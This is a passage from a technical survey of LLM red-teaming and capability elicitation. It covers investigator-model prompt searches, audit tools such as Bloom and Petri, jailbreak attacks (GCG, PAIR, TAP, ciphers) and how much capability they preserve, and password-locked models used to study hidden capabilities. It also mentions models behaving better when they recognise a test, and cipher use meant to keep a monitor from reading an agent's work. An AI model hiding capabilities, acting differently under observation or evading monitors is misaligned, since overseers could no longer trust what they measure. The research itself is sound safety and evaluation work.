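3. Further rounds of DPO penalise prompts that earlier investigators would have written. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and it pushes each round towards a new strategy.

The third stage was necessary because DPO tended to converge on one strategy, which was to put the target in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. When the target was a passage about red pandas, for example, the prompt contained most of the passage.

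A described behaviour takes the form of a rubric, which pairs a question about the response with the answer the tester is looking for. A judge model reads the response, and the score is the log probability that the judge gives that answer. In an early test, training the investigator directly on this score did no better than the first stage alone. Li and colleagues therefore split the problem between two models. One writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and the other finds a prompt that produces that response. The search again targets a specific string, but any response that satisfies the rubric counts as a success.

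The table shows success rates against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 25 prompts for each target. The harmful strings were sentences such as threats. The false claims were wrong answers from TruthfulQA, and the aberrant behaviours came from descriptions in a psychiatric diagnostic manual.

| Target | First stage only | After DPO | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strings | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
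| False claims | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviours | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Optimisation accounted for nearly all of the success with exact strings but added very little for described behaviours. Many responses can satisfy a description, so 25 prompts on the right subject will often produce one. Allowing 25 tries also makes the typical prompt look stronger than it was. For false claims, the average score after all rounds corresponds to a probability of about 7% that the judge would find the claim in the response, up from 5% after the first stage. Some of the successes may also be judge errors, because false positives accumulate over 25 tries.

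The near-perfect result on harmful strings is also less alarming than it looks. The example prompts that Li and colleagues give for these strings all contain the target and tell the model to repeat it, and copying a threat on command does not show that a model tends to threaten people.

The prompts were short and made of words, unlike typical GCG suffixes, but they were not always natural. Some prompts for harmful strings were full of misspellings and repeated phrases, while those for false claims could pass for real questions. One asked what cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the response suggested that the cape's colour helps, which is a common misconception. In another, the user claimed to be turning into a vampire after a bite, and the model played along. Under the rubric, this counts as support for a false belief about vampires, though many readers would call it fiction.

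### A lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs

Training an investigator model to elicit a described behaviour is difficult when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every response scores zero and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). The summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes investigators that write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The paper also introduces the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses match a written description.

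Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the method samples from a separate proposal model, which gives the investigator a smoother reward. Bounds of this kind usually have the following form, where p(y) is the probability that the tested model gives response y, q(y) is the probability that the proposal model gives it, and r(y) is the judge's score:

log Σ p(y) × r(y) ≥ Σ q(y) × [log p(y) + log r(y) − log q(y)]

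The left side is the log of the expected score from earlier sections. The right side needs only responses from the proposal model, which can produce the behaviour often.

Suppose a model can give a bad answer in a thousand wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, so the true rate of the behaviour is one in a thousand. If the proposal model always writes the same wording, the bound is one in a million, and raising it is the same as optimising for a target string. If the proposal model writes all thousand wordings equally often, the bound equals the true rate. A target-string objective is therefore a loose version of this bound, and a better proposal model tightens it.

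A good proposal model is hard to build. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled a billion responses from a small Qwen model to collect examples of rare behaviours, then tested how closely methods that use less compute could reproduce them. They measured separately whether each method covered the full range of sampled examples and whether the examples it produced were realistic. The behaviours were simple text patterns, such as the presence of a swear word, and occurred at rates from one in ten to one in 100,000.

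No method was both faithful to the original model's behaviour and light on computation. Writing a system prompt or steering the activations took little computation, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up after about a million uses, but someone must first find those examples by ordinary sampling, which the other methods are meant to avoid. A transcript from a steered or specially prompted model may therefore show a form of the behaviour that the original model would rarely produce.

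### Audits that score transcripts against a description

Other tools use a description without training an investigator. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that starts with a researcher's definition of a behaviour. One example is delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. A language model writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and then plays the user. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

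Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, using three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. To check Bloom, they gave models system prompts that induced ten unusual traits and compared them with the same models without those prompts. Bloom distinguished the prompted models from the unprompted ones for every trait except self-promotion, which the unprompted model displayed about as often. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a similar agent distinguished models with implanted behaviours from those without in 88% of runs.

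The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, but on only 40 transcripts, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using its own mistakes. The results also depended on which model played the user. For one trait, a tendency to grow more cheerful during a conversation, the gap between the altered and ordinary versions was about 6 points with most of these models but only 1 point with GPT-5. An audit can therefore miss a behaviour because its simulated user is bad at bringing it out.

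Bloom is less suitable when a judge has to check whether something is correct. This limits its use for invented facts, because the judge may not know the truth either. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from claims already known to be false.

Anthropic's other tool, Petri, explores many behaviours at once. An auditor model talks to the target, simulates its tools and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 scenarios with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript. It treats the scores as mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly elicit each behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

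Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers made Petri's scenarios more realistic and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of this recognition by a median of 47.3%. But the researchers relied mainly on cases where the model said it was in a test, and had no firm evidence about unstated recognition. The changes also hid some opportunities for misconduct so well that models missed them, which lowers misconduct scores without improving the model. Anthropic reports that a later add-on runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

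Written descriptions can have loopholes, and a search will find them. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, searched six open-weight models for odd or harmful responses to single prompts. Their first self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people label transcripts from the search and revised each rubric until the judge consistently matched the labels. The catalogue has more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, some harmless, such as a DeepSeek model replying in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Repeated sampling showed that some patterns appear in 1% of responses and others nearly always. These rates apply to the prompts in the catalogue and do not show how often users would see the behaviour.

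### Reachability and tendency

A prompt that nobody would write can show that a behaviour is reachable, meaning that some input produces it. It does not show that the model has a tendency towards it in ordinary use. If D(x) is the share of real queries that are x, then

P(behaviour in use) = Σ D(x) × P(behaviour | x), summed over every prompt x

A prompt search raises the probability of the behaviour on one prompt, however rarely users send that prompt. A gibberish prompt that works 90% of the time adds nothing to the number of failures in use if no user ever types it. A type of question that makes up one query in a thousand and goes wrong 0.5% of the time adds five failures per million queries, or 500 a day for a service that receives a hundred million queries daily. Eshra and colleagues therefore define the risk of rare behaviour in terms of the model, the measure and the distribution of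 prompts.

The naturalness term in the investigator's objective partly addresses this objection. If β₁ and β₂ were both 1, the ideal investigator would produce prompts in proportion to P(x) × P(y | x). This product matches the terms of the sum, except that P(x) is a language model's estimate of natural text instead of the real distribution of queries. In the experiments on false claims, however, β₂ was only 0.1. Schwettmann also acknowledges that Transluce's investigators do not show how likely their situations are in the real world.

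Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of query instead of single prompts. A model trained on real queries writes many examples of each category, and the search looks for categories that often elicit responses violating a principle, such as not being sexist. For example, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A new query in such a category is likely to elicit a similar violation, even if it doesn't repeat an earlier prompt exactly. The method needed far fewer queries than random sampling to find these categories. To estimate how often violations would occur in use, a developer would still need to know how common the category is.

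Even when the prompts are realistic, a search that also selects the responses can find ones the model would rarely give. *BLOOM-WILT* adds optimisation to Bloom by rewriting the simulated user's messages and favouring words that the model would use if told to show the behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by a small Qwen model, the average score rose from 51% with repeated sampling to 100%. The study considers the responses plausible without such an instruction because the unmodified model assigned their words an average probability of 56%, slightly higher than before. But an average can hide a few very unlikely words. If 97 words have a probability of 60% and three have 1%, the average is still 58%, although those three words alone make the response a million times less likely. The transcripts are useful as examples for training or for testing monitors, but the 100% is not the rate at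 which the model encourages self-harm.

Real conversations give more direct evidence of a tendency. Stanford's DelusionEval takes excerpts from users' past conversations and has new models write the next reply. Every model tested gave fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original transcripts contained, but all still showed some of these behaviours. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for misconduct in real use of coding agents, which also avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

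The realism objection carries much less weight when there is a deliberate attacker. An attacker chooses the prompt, so the risk depends on the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour they can reach, not the average over ordinary queries. A program can send gibberish as easily as an ordinary question, and a secret has to leak only once. The remaining limit is whether the attacker could find the prompt, given their access to the model and their budget. The gibberish prompts of Geiping and colleagues are good evidence of this risk, at least where the attacker can run the search on the model's weights or where prompts found on another model also work on the target.

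This reply does not apply to some behaviours, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. There, the person writing the prompts is usually the one harmed and has no reason to search for a strange suffix. A test for this behaviour therefore needs prompts that such users might write, unless the concern is a third party who controls the system prompt or a document the chatbot reads.

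## How much capability an attacked model keeps

An attacker who gets a model to answer a dangerous question also needs the answer to be right, but few people are qualified to check it. Even an expert who found a mistake could not tell whether the attack had caused it or the model would have made it anyway. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking models that refused to answer questions with easily checked answers, such as school mathematics.

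### Making a model refuse mathematics

The tests used 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems from MATH, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The WMDP benchmark tests biosecurity knowledge as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

Models normally answer these questions, so the researchers first made them refuse, either with a system prompt that forbade the subject or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. In both cases they could also test the original model as a baseline.

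A third method relied on the model's existing safety training. A language model rewrote the GSM8K problems to be about subjects like bombs or drug trafficking while keeping the arithmetic the same. Strange wording can cause mistakes by itself, so the researchers also made a harmless version about subjects like unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the harmless version.

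Most of the models refused reliably. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of GSM8K problems under the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. Refusal training did not seem to reduce general capability. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 84% on humanities and social science questions before the training and 85% after it.

### The formula

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when it answers under an attack:

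jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under attack) / baseline accuracy

The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solves 93.9% of GSM8K problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91%, which cut the model's accuracy to about 8.5% (93.9% × (1 − 0.91)).

Accuracy under attack is measured only on the questions the attacked model answered. Refusals lower the success rate but do not affect the tax, so an attack can have a low tax and still be of little use. Suppose one attack gets answers to 20% of the WMDP questions with no tax, and another gets answers to 80% with a tax of 50%. This Llama model's baseline accuracy on WMDP is 79.2%, so the first attack yields correct answers to about 16% of all the questions and the second to about 32%.

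Leaving out refusals can also bias the tax, because the baseline covers every question. If an attack works mainly on easy questions, the tax will look too small.

Guessing limits the tax on multiple-choice questions. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about 25% right, and its tax would be (79.2 − 25) / 79.2, or 68%. On GSM8K the model has to produce a number, so the tax can approach 100%. A higher tax on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that attacks harm reasoning more than knowledge.

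### Results by attack

The table gives the main results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama with a system prompt that told it to refuse.

| Attack | What it changes | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary instruction | Adds permission to the system prompt | None |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains the model to answer | Little |
| Many-shot prompting | Adds up to 200 examples of the model answering | Little |
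| GCG | Adds a suffix | Much less than TAP on GSM8K |
| Translation | Puts the question into another language | Over 40% on the hardest MATH problems |
| TAP | Rewrites the text around the question | Over 40% on the hardest MATH problems |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | 91% on GSM8K, over 80% on the hardest MATH problems |

The entry for GCG is an inference based on results from Nikolić and colleagues. They report that GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on GSM8K but reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and that TAP was among the attacks that reduced it most.

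An attack's success rate predicted the tax poorly. On WMDP, fine-tuning and PAIR had similar success rates, but PAIR reduced accuracy far more. Many-shot prompting preserved accuracy well but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions. A tester who considered only success rates could easily choose an attack that hides most of the model's capability.

The attacks that preserved accuracy show that the model kept its knowledge through refusal training, and that a large drop in accuracy under another attack comes from that attack. Fine-tuning is slightly weaker evidence for this, because it trains the model on correct answers and could teach it something about the subject or the expected format.

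The attacks also made answers less accurate when the refusals came from a model's own safety training. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the rewritten problems, but the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

Wrong answers can look as careful as right ones. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more kilograms of cargo one worker earned than another after several raises. Under many-shot prompting, it gave a detailed explanation but assigned some of the raises to the wrong period, and answered 7 instead of 20.

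The tax was not consistently higher on harder problems. PAIR and TAP had their highest taxes on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics in the study. However, the model's baseline accuracy on the hardest MATH problems was only 44.5%, so losing more than 80% of that left it solving fewer than 9% of them.

### Stronger models and many ciphers

Nikolić and colleagues found that attacks reduced capability by about the same amount in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 attacks on five Claude models and found that the more capable models lost much less.

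Nineteen of the attacks used ciphers, which encode the request and sometimes the answer. The other nine used methods such as role play, inserted instructions and GCG strings. All the questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and came from five benchmarks:

- WMDP's biology questions
- GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science
- VCT, on virology, without its image questions
- ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols
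- CloningScenarios, on DNA cloning

An attacker would probably adjust the wording to get the best answers. The researchers therefore tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the result from the best one for each combination of model, attack and benchmark. They chose the baselines in the same way. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the average accuracy under the 28 attacks.

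| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, no attack | Haiku 4.5, attacked | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, no attack | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| VCT | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, where it lost about 25%, compared with an average of 3.5% on the other four benchmarks. The baseline scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. One lucky answer would then raise the baseline by 3 percentage points and make the loss look larger.

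The raw percentages understate the damage to Haiku, because it could get some answers right by guessing. On WMDP, its accuracy fell by 33%, but the part of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing fell by 47%. For Opus, that part fell by about 3%.

GCG strings barely reduced capability on any of the models. However, the researchers put strings that others had already computed around harmless questions, so the result shows only that these models can ignore a stretch of strange text. A string strong enough to stop one of them from refusing might still make its answers worse.

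In tests against deployed safeguards, Zhu, Wang and colleagues also found that an attack can succeed with little loss of capability.

The stronger models did better partly because they were better at reading ciphers. In three of the models' answers to GPQA questions, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with answering correctly. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

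Attacks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to do more damage. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that longer additions always did more damage. The pattern held for both ciphers and the other attacks. Once the researchers accounted for the text's length, they detected no effect from how unusual it was, as measured by how well a model could predict it.

### Reasoning and longer tasks

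Attacks reduced accuracy more on questions that need more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a benchmark needs, Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy under the best prompting strategy. The difference averaged 1 point on WMDP and 25 points on GPQA. Averaged over the models, attacks removed 12.0% of normal accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA.

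The pattern was clear for the stronger models but absent for Haiku 4.5, which often failed to decode the question. The evidence comes from only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. The researchers suggest that handling a complicated attack uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over several steps, but they did not test this explanation.

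A further preliminary test used 30 open-ended biology tasks that required an agent to search for information, delegate work to other agents and combine the results. The model was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusal training could not explain any loss in score. It scored 58.6% without an attack. Nine attacks reduced this score by 40% on average, with individual reductions ranging from 2% to 76%. For the same model on ordinary questions, the reduction was 8% to 15%.

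The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how much capability a skilled attacker would lose. In the five attacks that used ciphers, the researchers wanted the agent to work in cipher throughout, since a monitor could otherwise read what it was doing. On average, it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Using the cipher in every turn might have reduced capability more, and attacks better adapted to agents might have reduced it less. An earlier benchmark for agents, AgentHarm, found little loss of capability, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that it tested only one attack.

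### Why the studies disagree about stronger models

Both studies can be right, because they tested different attacks on models of different strength. On WMDP, the largest Llama model had a baseline of 82.8%, and the weakest Claude model in the Anthropic study had 82.2%. The studies chose their prompts differently, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but the weakest Claude model seems about as capable as the largest Llama model. The tax could stay level across the Llama models and fall across the more capable Claude models.

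The choice of attacks probably matters more. A cipher preserves all the information in a question, so a model that is good enough at decoding can recover it, and the loss should shrink as models improve. PAIR and TAP can drop a number or change the question's meaning, and no model can reliably recover information missing from the prompt. The Anthropic study included no attacks in which a language model rewrites each request, although these had caused the largest losses in the earlier study.

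Prompting also favoured the stronger Claude models. The best strategy for Haiku 4.5 was most often to ask the question directly, while for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort it was most often to tell the model to decode the text first. Letting each model use its best strategy is realistic, but it helps models that can follow complicated instructions. Nikolić and colleagues did not search over prompting strategies in this way.

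The tasks differed too. The 91% tax was measured on mathematics problems with numerical answers, while the Anthropic study used only multiple-choice science questions, where guessing limits how far accuracy can fall.

The two measures also differ slightly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the total number of benchmark questions, so a refusal or an unreadable answer counts as wrong. If a model refused a fifth of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as usual, its jailbreak tax would be zero, but its loss by their measure would be 20%.

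The Anthropic results are better evidence about recent models, but they cover one developer's models and mostly cipher attacks. Anthropic has released stronger models since. Zhu, Wang and colleagues expect future models to keep more of their capabilities under attack. This is plausible for ciphers but less certain for attacks that change the question.

### The objective and the permitted edit

Nikolić and colleagues found that PAIR and TAP, which use a semantic objective (a judge's score), made the model's answers much worse. GCG, which uses a target string (an affirmative prefix), did much less damage. The semantic objective therefore seems to produce worse answers, but the attacks also differ in how they change the prompt. PAIR and TAP rewrite it, whereas GCG leaves the question as it is and adds a suffix, so the rewriting may explain some of the difference.

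Suppose the original question is how much a shop earns in a week if it sells 5 melons a day at $2 each. An attacker model rewrites this as a story but leaves out the week. The target model answers $10, which is correct for the rewritten question, but the answer to the original is $70. A judge that only checks whether the model complied would still give $10 full marks. GCG keeps the original question in the prompt, so the target model can still work out the right answer.

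The table sorts the searches by objective and permitted edit, and gives what researchers measured in each case.

| | Adds a suffix to the question | Can rewrite the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target string | GCG: correctness | GCG generating the whole prompt: completeness and faithfulness |
| Judge's score | Judge-guided GCG: harmfulness | PAIR and TAP: correctness |

The two combinations for which correctness was measured differ in objective, edit and search method, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the damage.

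The AdvPrefix study by Zhu, Amos and colleagues gives some evidence about the edit alone. Using the standard prefix, they ran GCG either to add a 40-token suffix to the request or to generate an entire 40-token prompt. In the second case, the prompt did not include the request, so only the target prefix tied the search to the subject. The table shows how often the response was unfaithful to the request.

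| Model | All responses, suffix | All responses, whole prompt | Non-refusals, suffix | Non-refusals, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24% | 58% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama 3 | 25% | 34% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 17% | 39% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 | 74% | 82% | 78% | 82% |

Unfaithful responses became much more common on the three Llama models, but mostly because the models stopped refusing. Among non-refusals, the unfaithful share rose by only 2 to 10 points. It rose on all four models, which fits the idea that a freer edit lets the search drift from the request, but with 50 requests the smaller differences could easily be noise.

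When GCG generated the whole prompt, changing its objective from the standard prefix to a selected one cut the share of unfaithful responses from 58% to 25% on Llama 2, from 34% to 18% on Llama 3 and from 82% to 37% on Gemma 2, but left it at 39% on Llama 3.1. Both prefixes are target strings, so this does not compare a target string with a semantic objective. The figures also don't measure correctness, since a faithful answer can be wrong.

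Nikolić and colleagues anticipated the problem with rewriting. They instructed TAP's attacker model not to change the core of the question, and they ran a version of PAIR with a similar instruction. TAP still reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest problems. Either the attacker model changed the questions anyway, or the added story distracted the attacked model. Distraction is plausible because the Anthropic study linked added tokens to lost accuracy.

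A tester could separate these explanations from the effects of refusal training by giving the rewritten prompt to the original model, as it was before that training. If that model also got the answer wrong, the rewriting would be the cause. Souly and colleagues' experiment with harmless general-knowledge questions used the same idea.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have both changed only the objective and measured whether the answers were correct. Geisler and colleagues came closest to changing only the objective. They replaced GCG's affirmative prefix with a judge's score and kept the rest of the method largely the same, but they measured harmfulness instead of correctness.

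Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, comes closer to meeting the second requirement. It often measures success by accuracy on WMDP, so it can show whether an attack recovered the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) studied an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations when it detects a hazardous subject. Earlier work had found GCG ineffective against this method. The study's enhanced version of GCG gave some tokens more weight in the loss and placed the optimised text before the question instead of after it, to stop the model from detecting the subject. Any improvement could therefore come from the loss, the position of the text or both.

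The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up. A tester could take a model trained to refuse GSM8K problems, run GCG with the same suffix length and computing budget for each objective, and compare the accuracy of the answers. Repeating the runs while allowing the attack to rewrite the question would show how much accuracy is lost to the rewriting.

The tester could also reward correct answers directly. Geisler and colleagues note that their method works with other scores, including one for factual accuracy. The search would then reward the same thing the test measures. But on a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, it could succeed by finding a suffix that makes the model output "B", whether or not the model could work out the answer without it.

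Che and colleagues guarded against this in their own tests on unlearned models by optimising each attack to work on any question. A suffix that always produced "B" would fail whenever the right answer was another letter, so an attack that raises accuracy on many new questions is much better evidence that the model has the knowledge.

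## Choosing an elicitation method for dangerous-capability evaluations

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release, on long questions about biological threats. The model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so the score reflected its refusal training and did not measure its knowledge. After further training to stop the refusals and make it better at biology, the model scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough estimate of how human experts would score.

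### Capability tests and safeguard tests

The purpose of a capability test is to find out what a model could do if nothing held it back. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that from the model as deployed, with its refusal training and any filters in place. A plain score from the deployed model mixes the two:

score = share of tasks attempted × accuracy on those tasks

A model that attempts 5% of the tasks and gets 80% of those right scores 4%, the same as a model that attempts every task and gets 4% right. The first model would be dangerous if someone got past its refusals, but the second would not.

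A developer can distinguish a model's inability from its refusal by running the same task on a helpful-only version and the fully trained version. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 with a simulated influence campaign. The helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

The objectives described in earlier sections suit different tests.

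| What the search or training rewards | What a success shows | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| An affirmative prefix | Some prompt makes the model agree | Safeguard tests |
| A judge's rating of harm | Some prompt produces responses that the judge accepts | Safeguard tests, with a separate check on the judge |
| The absence of refusal | Some change to the prompt or activations stops the refusals | Preparing a model for a capability test |
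| Variety over many responses | Harmful responses turn up in repeated sampling | Safeguard tests of widely used models |
| Correct answers | The model can do the task under the test's conditions | Capability tests |

Rewarding correct answers is a semantic objective too, but it needs tasks with answers that someone can check.

### What a tester can infer from a score

Let C be the highest score a model could reach on a task by any method open to the people the tester is worried about. If the tester tries k methods and gets the scores s₁ to s_k, then

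C ≥ the highest of s₁, …, s_k

Each successful attack can raise this lower bound on C. A failed attack scores zero, and C is at least zero for every model, so the failure does not change the bound.

Correct performance does not always give a lower bound on capability, because the prompt may have supplied the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of a model that translates single French words. A fair test can prompt the model to imitate a professional translator, but can't include a French dictionary in the prompt. The model may also have found the answers online, which is why Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their hacking challenges.

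Reporting the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under each of ten prompts, and the tester uses 100 questions. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will average about 58%. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

A good score on a test may also be a poor guide to what a model can do outside it. Anthropic plans to drop one automated biology test from future system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, because it doubts that the scores do much to predict whether the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

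The claim that a failed attack gives no upper bound is correct as logic, but a tester can reasonably object that repeated failure is still evidence. How much evidence depends on how often the method would have found the capability if it had been there. Suppose the tester thinks at first that there is a 50% chance that the model has it. If the method finds capabilities that exist 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to

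(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If an elicitation method succeeds on only 10% of models that have a dangerous capability, a failure lowers the chance that a model has it from 50% to just 47%. Readers can't do this calculation if a test report lists the attacks tried but not how often they work on models known to have the capability.

Removing refusals before the test usually raises the lower bound on capability, as it did for gpt-oss. But it can also impair the model, and a helpful-only model may still refuse some tasks. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It also thinks this version may have been more prone to poor scientific judgement than the final one. A tester with access to both versions can run each task on both and keep the better score.

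Fine-tuning on the task can raise the score further, but it may teach the model something it did not know. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Under these definitions, the model did not possess a skill that it learned during the test. This matters if the threat is someone who can only send prompts, because the result may overstate what they could get, but it makes little difference if they have downloaded the weights and can train the model themselves.

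### Password-locked models

To find out how often a method detects a hidden capability, researchers need models known to have one. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

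The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered programming, competition mathematics, general-knowledge questions, and explanations of mistakes in code. The table groups the outcomes by what the tester had available.

| Available to the tester | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| A handful of good worked answers | Nearly all of it on programming and mathematics |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it on general knowledge |
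| Worked answers from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level, but often far from all |
| A way to mark the model's own answers, which are sometimes right | Most of it on programming and explaining mistakes |
| A way to mark the model's own answers, which are almost never right | Slow progress or none |

On the tasks that needed long answers, one worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so it must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed far more examples, probably because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

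A model that had learned to hide its ability in both programming and mathematics regained both after training on examples of just one, generally even when the subjects had different passwords. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was much less effective.

The two kinds of fine-tuning correspond to two of the objectives used in prompt searches. Training on worked answers is a target-string objective applied to the weights, because it raises the likelihood of fixed texts. It provides a clear training signal from the first step, but the model can also learn the texts' flaws. Training on marks is a semantic objective that rewards any correct answer. However, it has nothing to reinforce until the model produces one, just as a judge-guided search makes little progress while every sampled response is a refusal.

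Training on worked answers did poorly when the task was explaining mistakes in code. Even with many examples, fine-tuning on reference explanations left the model well short of its performance with the password, probably because it had originally learned this skill from rewards and had become better than the references. When the researchers trained on the strong model's own answers instead, the gap almost disappeared.

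Fine-tuning on expert-written examples is a serious problem for tests of current models, which can outscore those experts. On a test of practical virology knowledge, experts average 22%, and Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Examples written by those experts might lower such a model's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly thought that fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude model weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3.

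Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides a capability for some other reason, because the password works as a simple switch and training made the strong behaviour unusually prominent. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, though still only a few. The researchers also made no special effort to protect the lock against jailbreaks, so they consider these models a poor test of methods that only change the prompt.

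### Changing the weights instead of the prompt

Che and colleagues compared prompt attacks with tampering, which changes a model's activations or weights. They used eight unlearning methods to make versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget hazardous biology, and saved several checkpoints from each. With one published model added, they had 65 models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering. The table shows how accurately the original model and four of the unlearned ones answered WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

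| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (the circuit-breaker method) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A short fine-tuning run recovered most of the subject knowledge of the model with representation rerouting. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that this model knew almost nothing about the subject. The biology papers used in the run may have taught the model a little, but so few papers can hardly explain a gain of about 40 points. The model that best resisted tampering was also barely fluent, which makes its resistance much less useful.

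Fine-tuning can't establish an upper bound on what prompts would achieve, but in practice it came close. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a later attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers had not seen, on 60 of the models. It is still risky to treat the fine-tuned score as a ceiling, because the Institute's attack did better on the other five models and, in the first row of the table, prompts improved the original model more than tampering did.

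Milder forms of tampering were more useful for prediction. Changing the activations, pruning the weights, or fine-tuning on harmless text did not always recover more than prompts did, but their success tended to correlate with that of prompt attacks across models. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between forecast and result, from 0.77 to 0.83, with four attacks used in each case.

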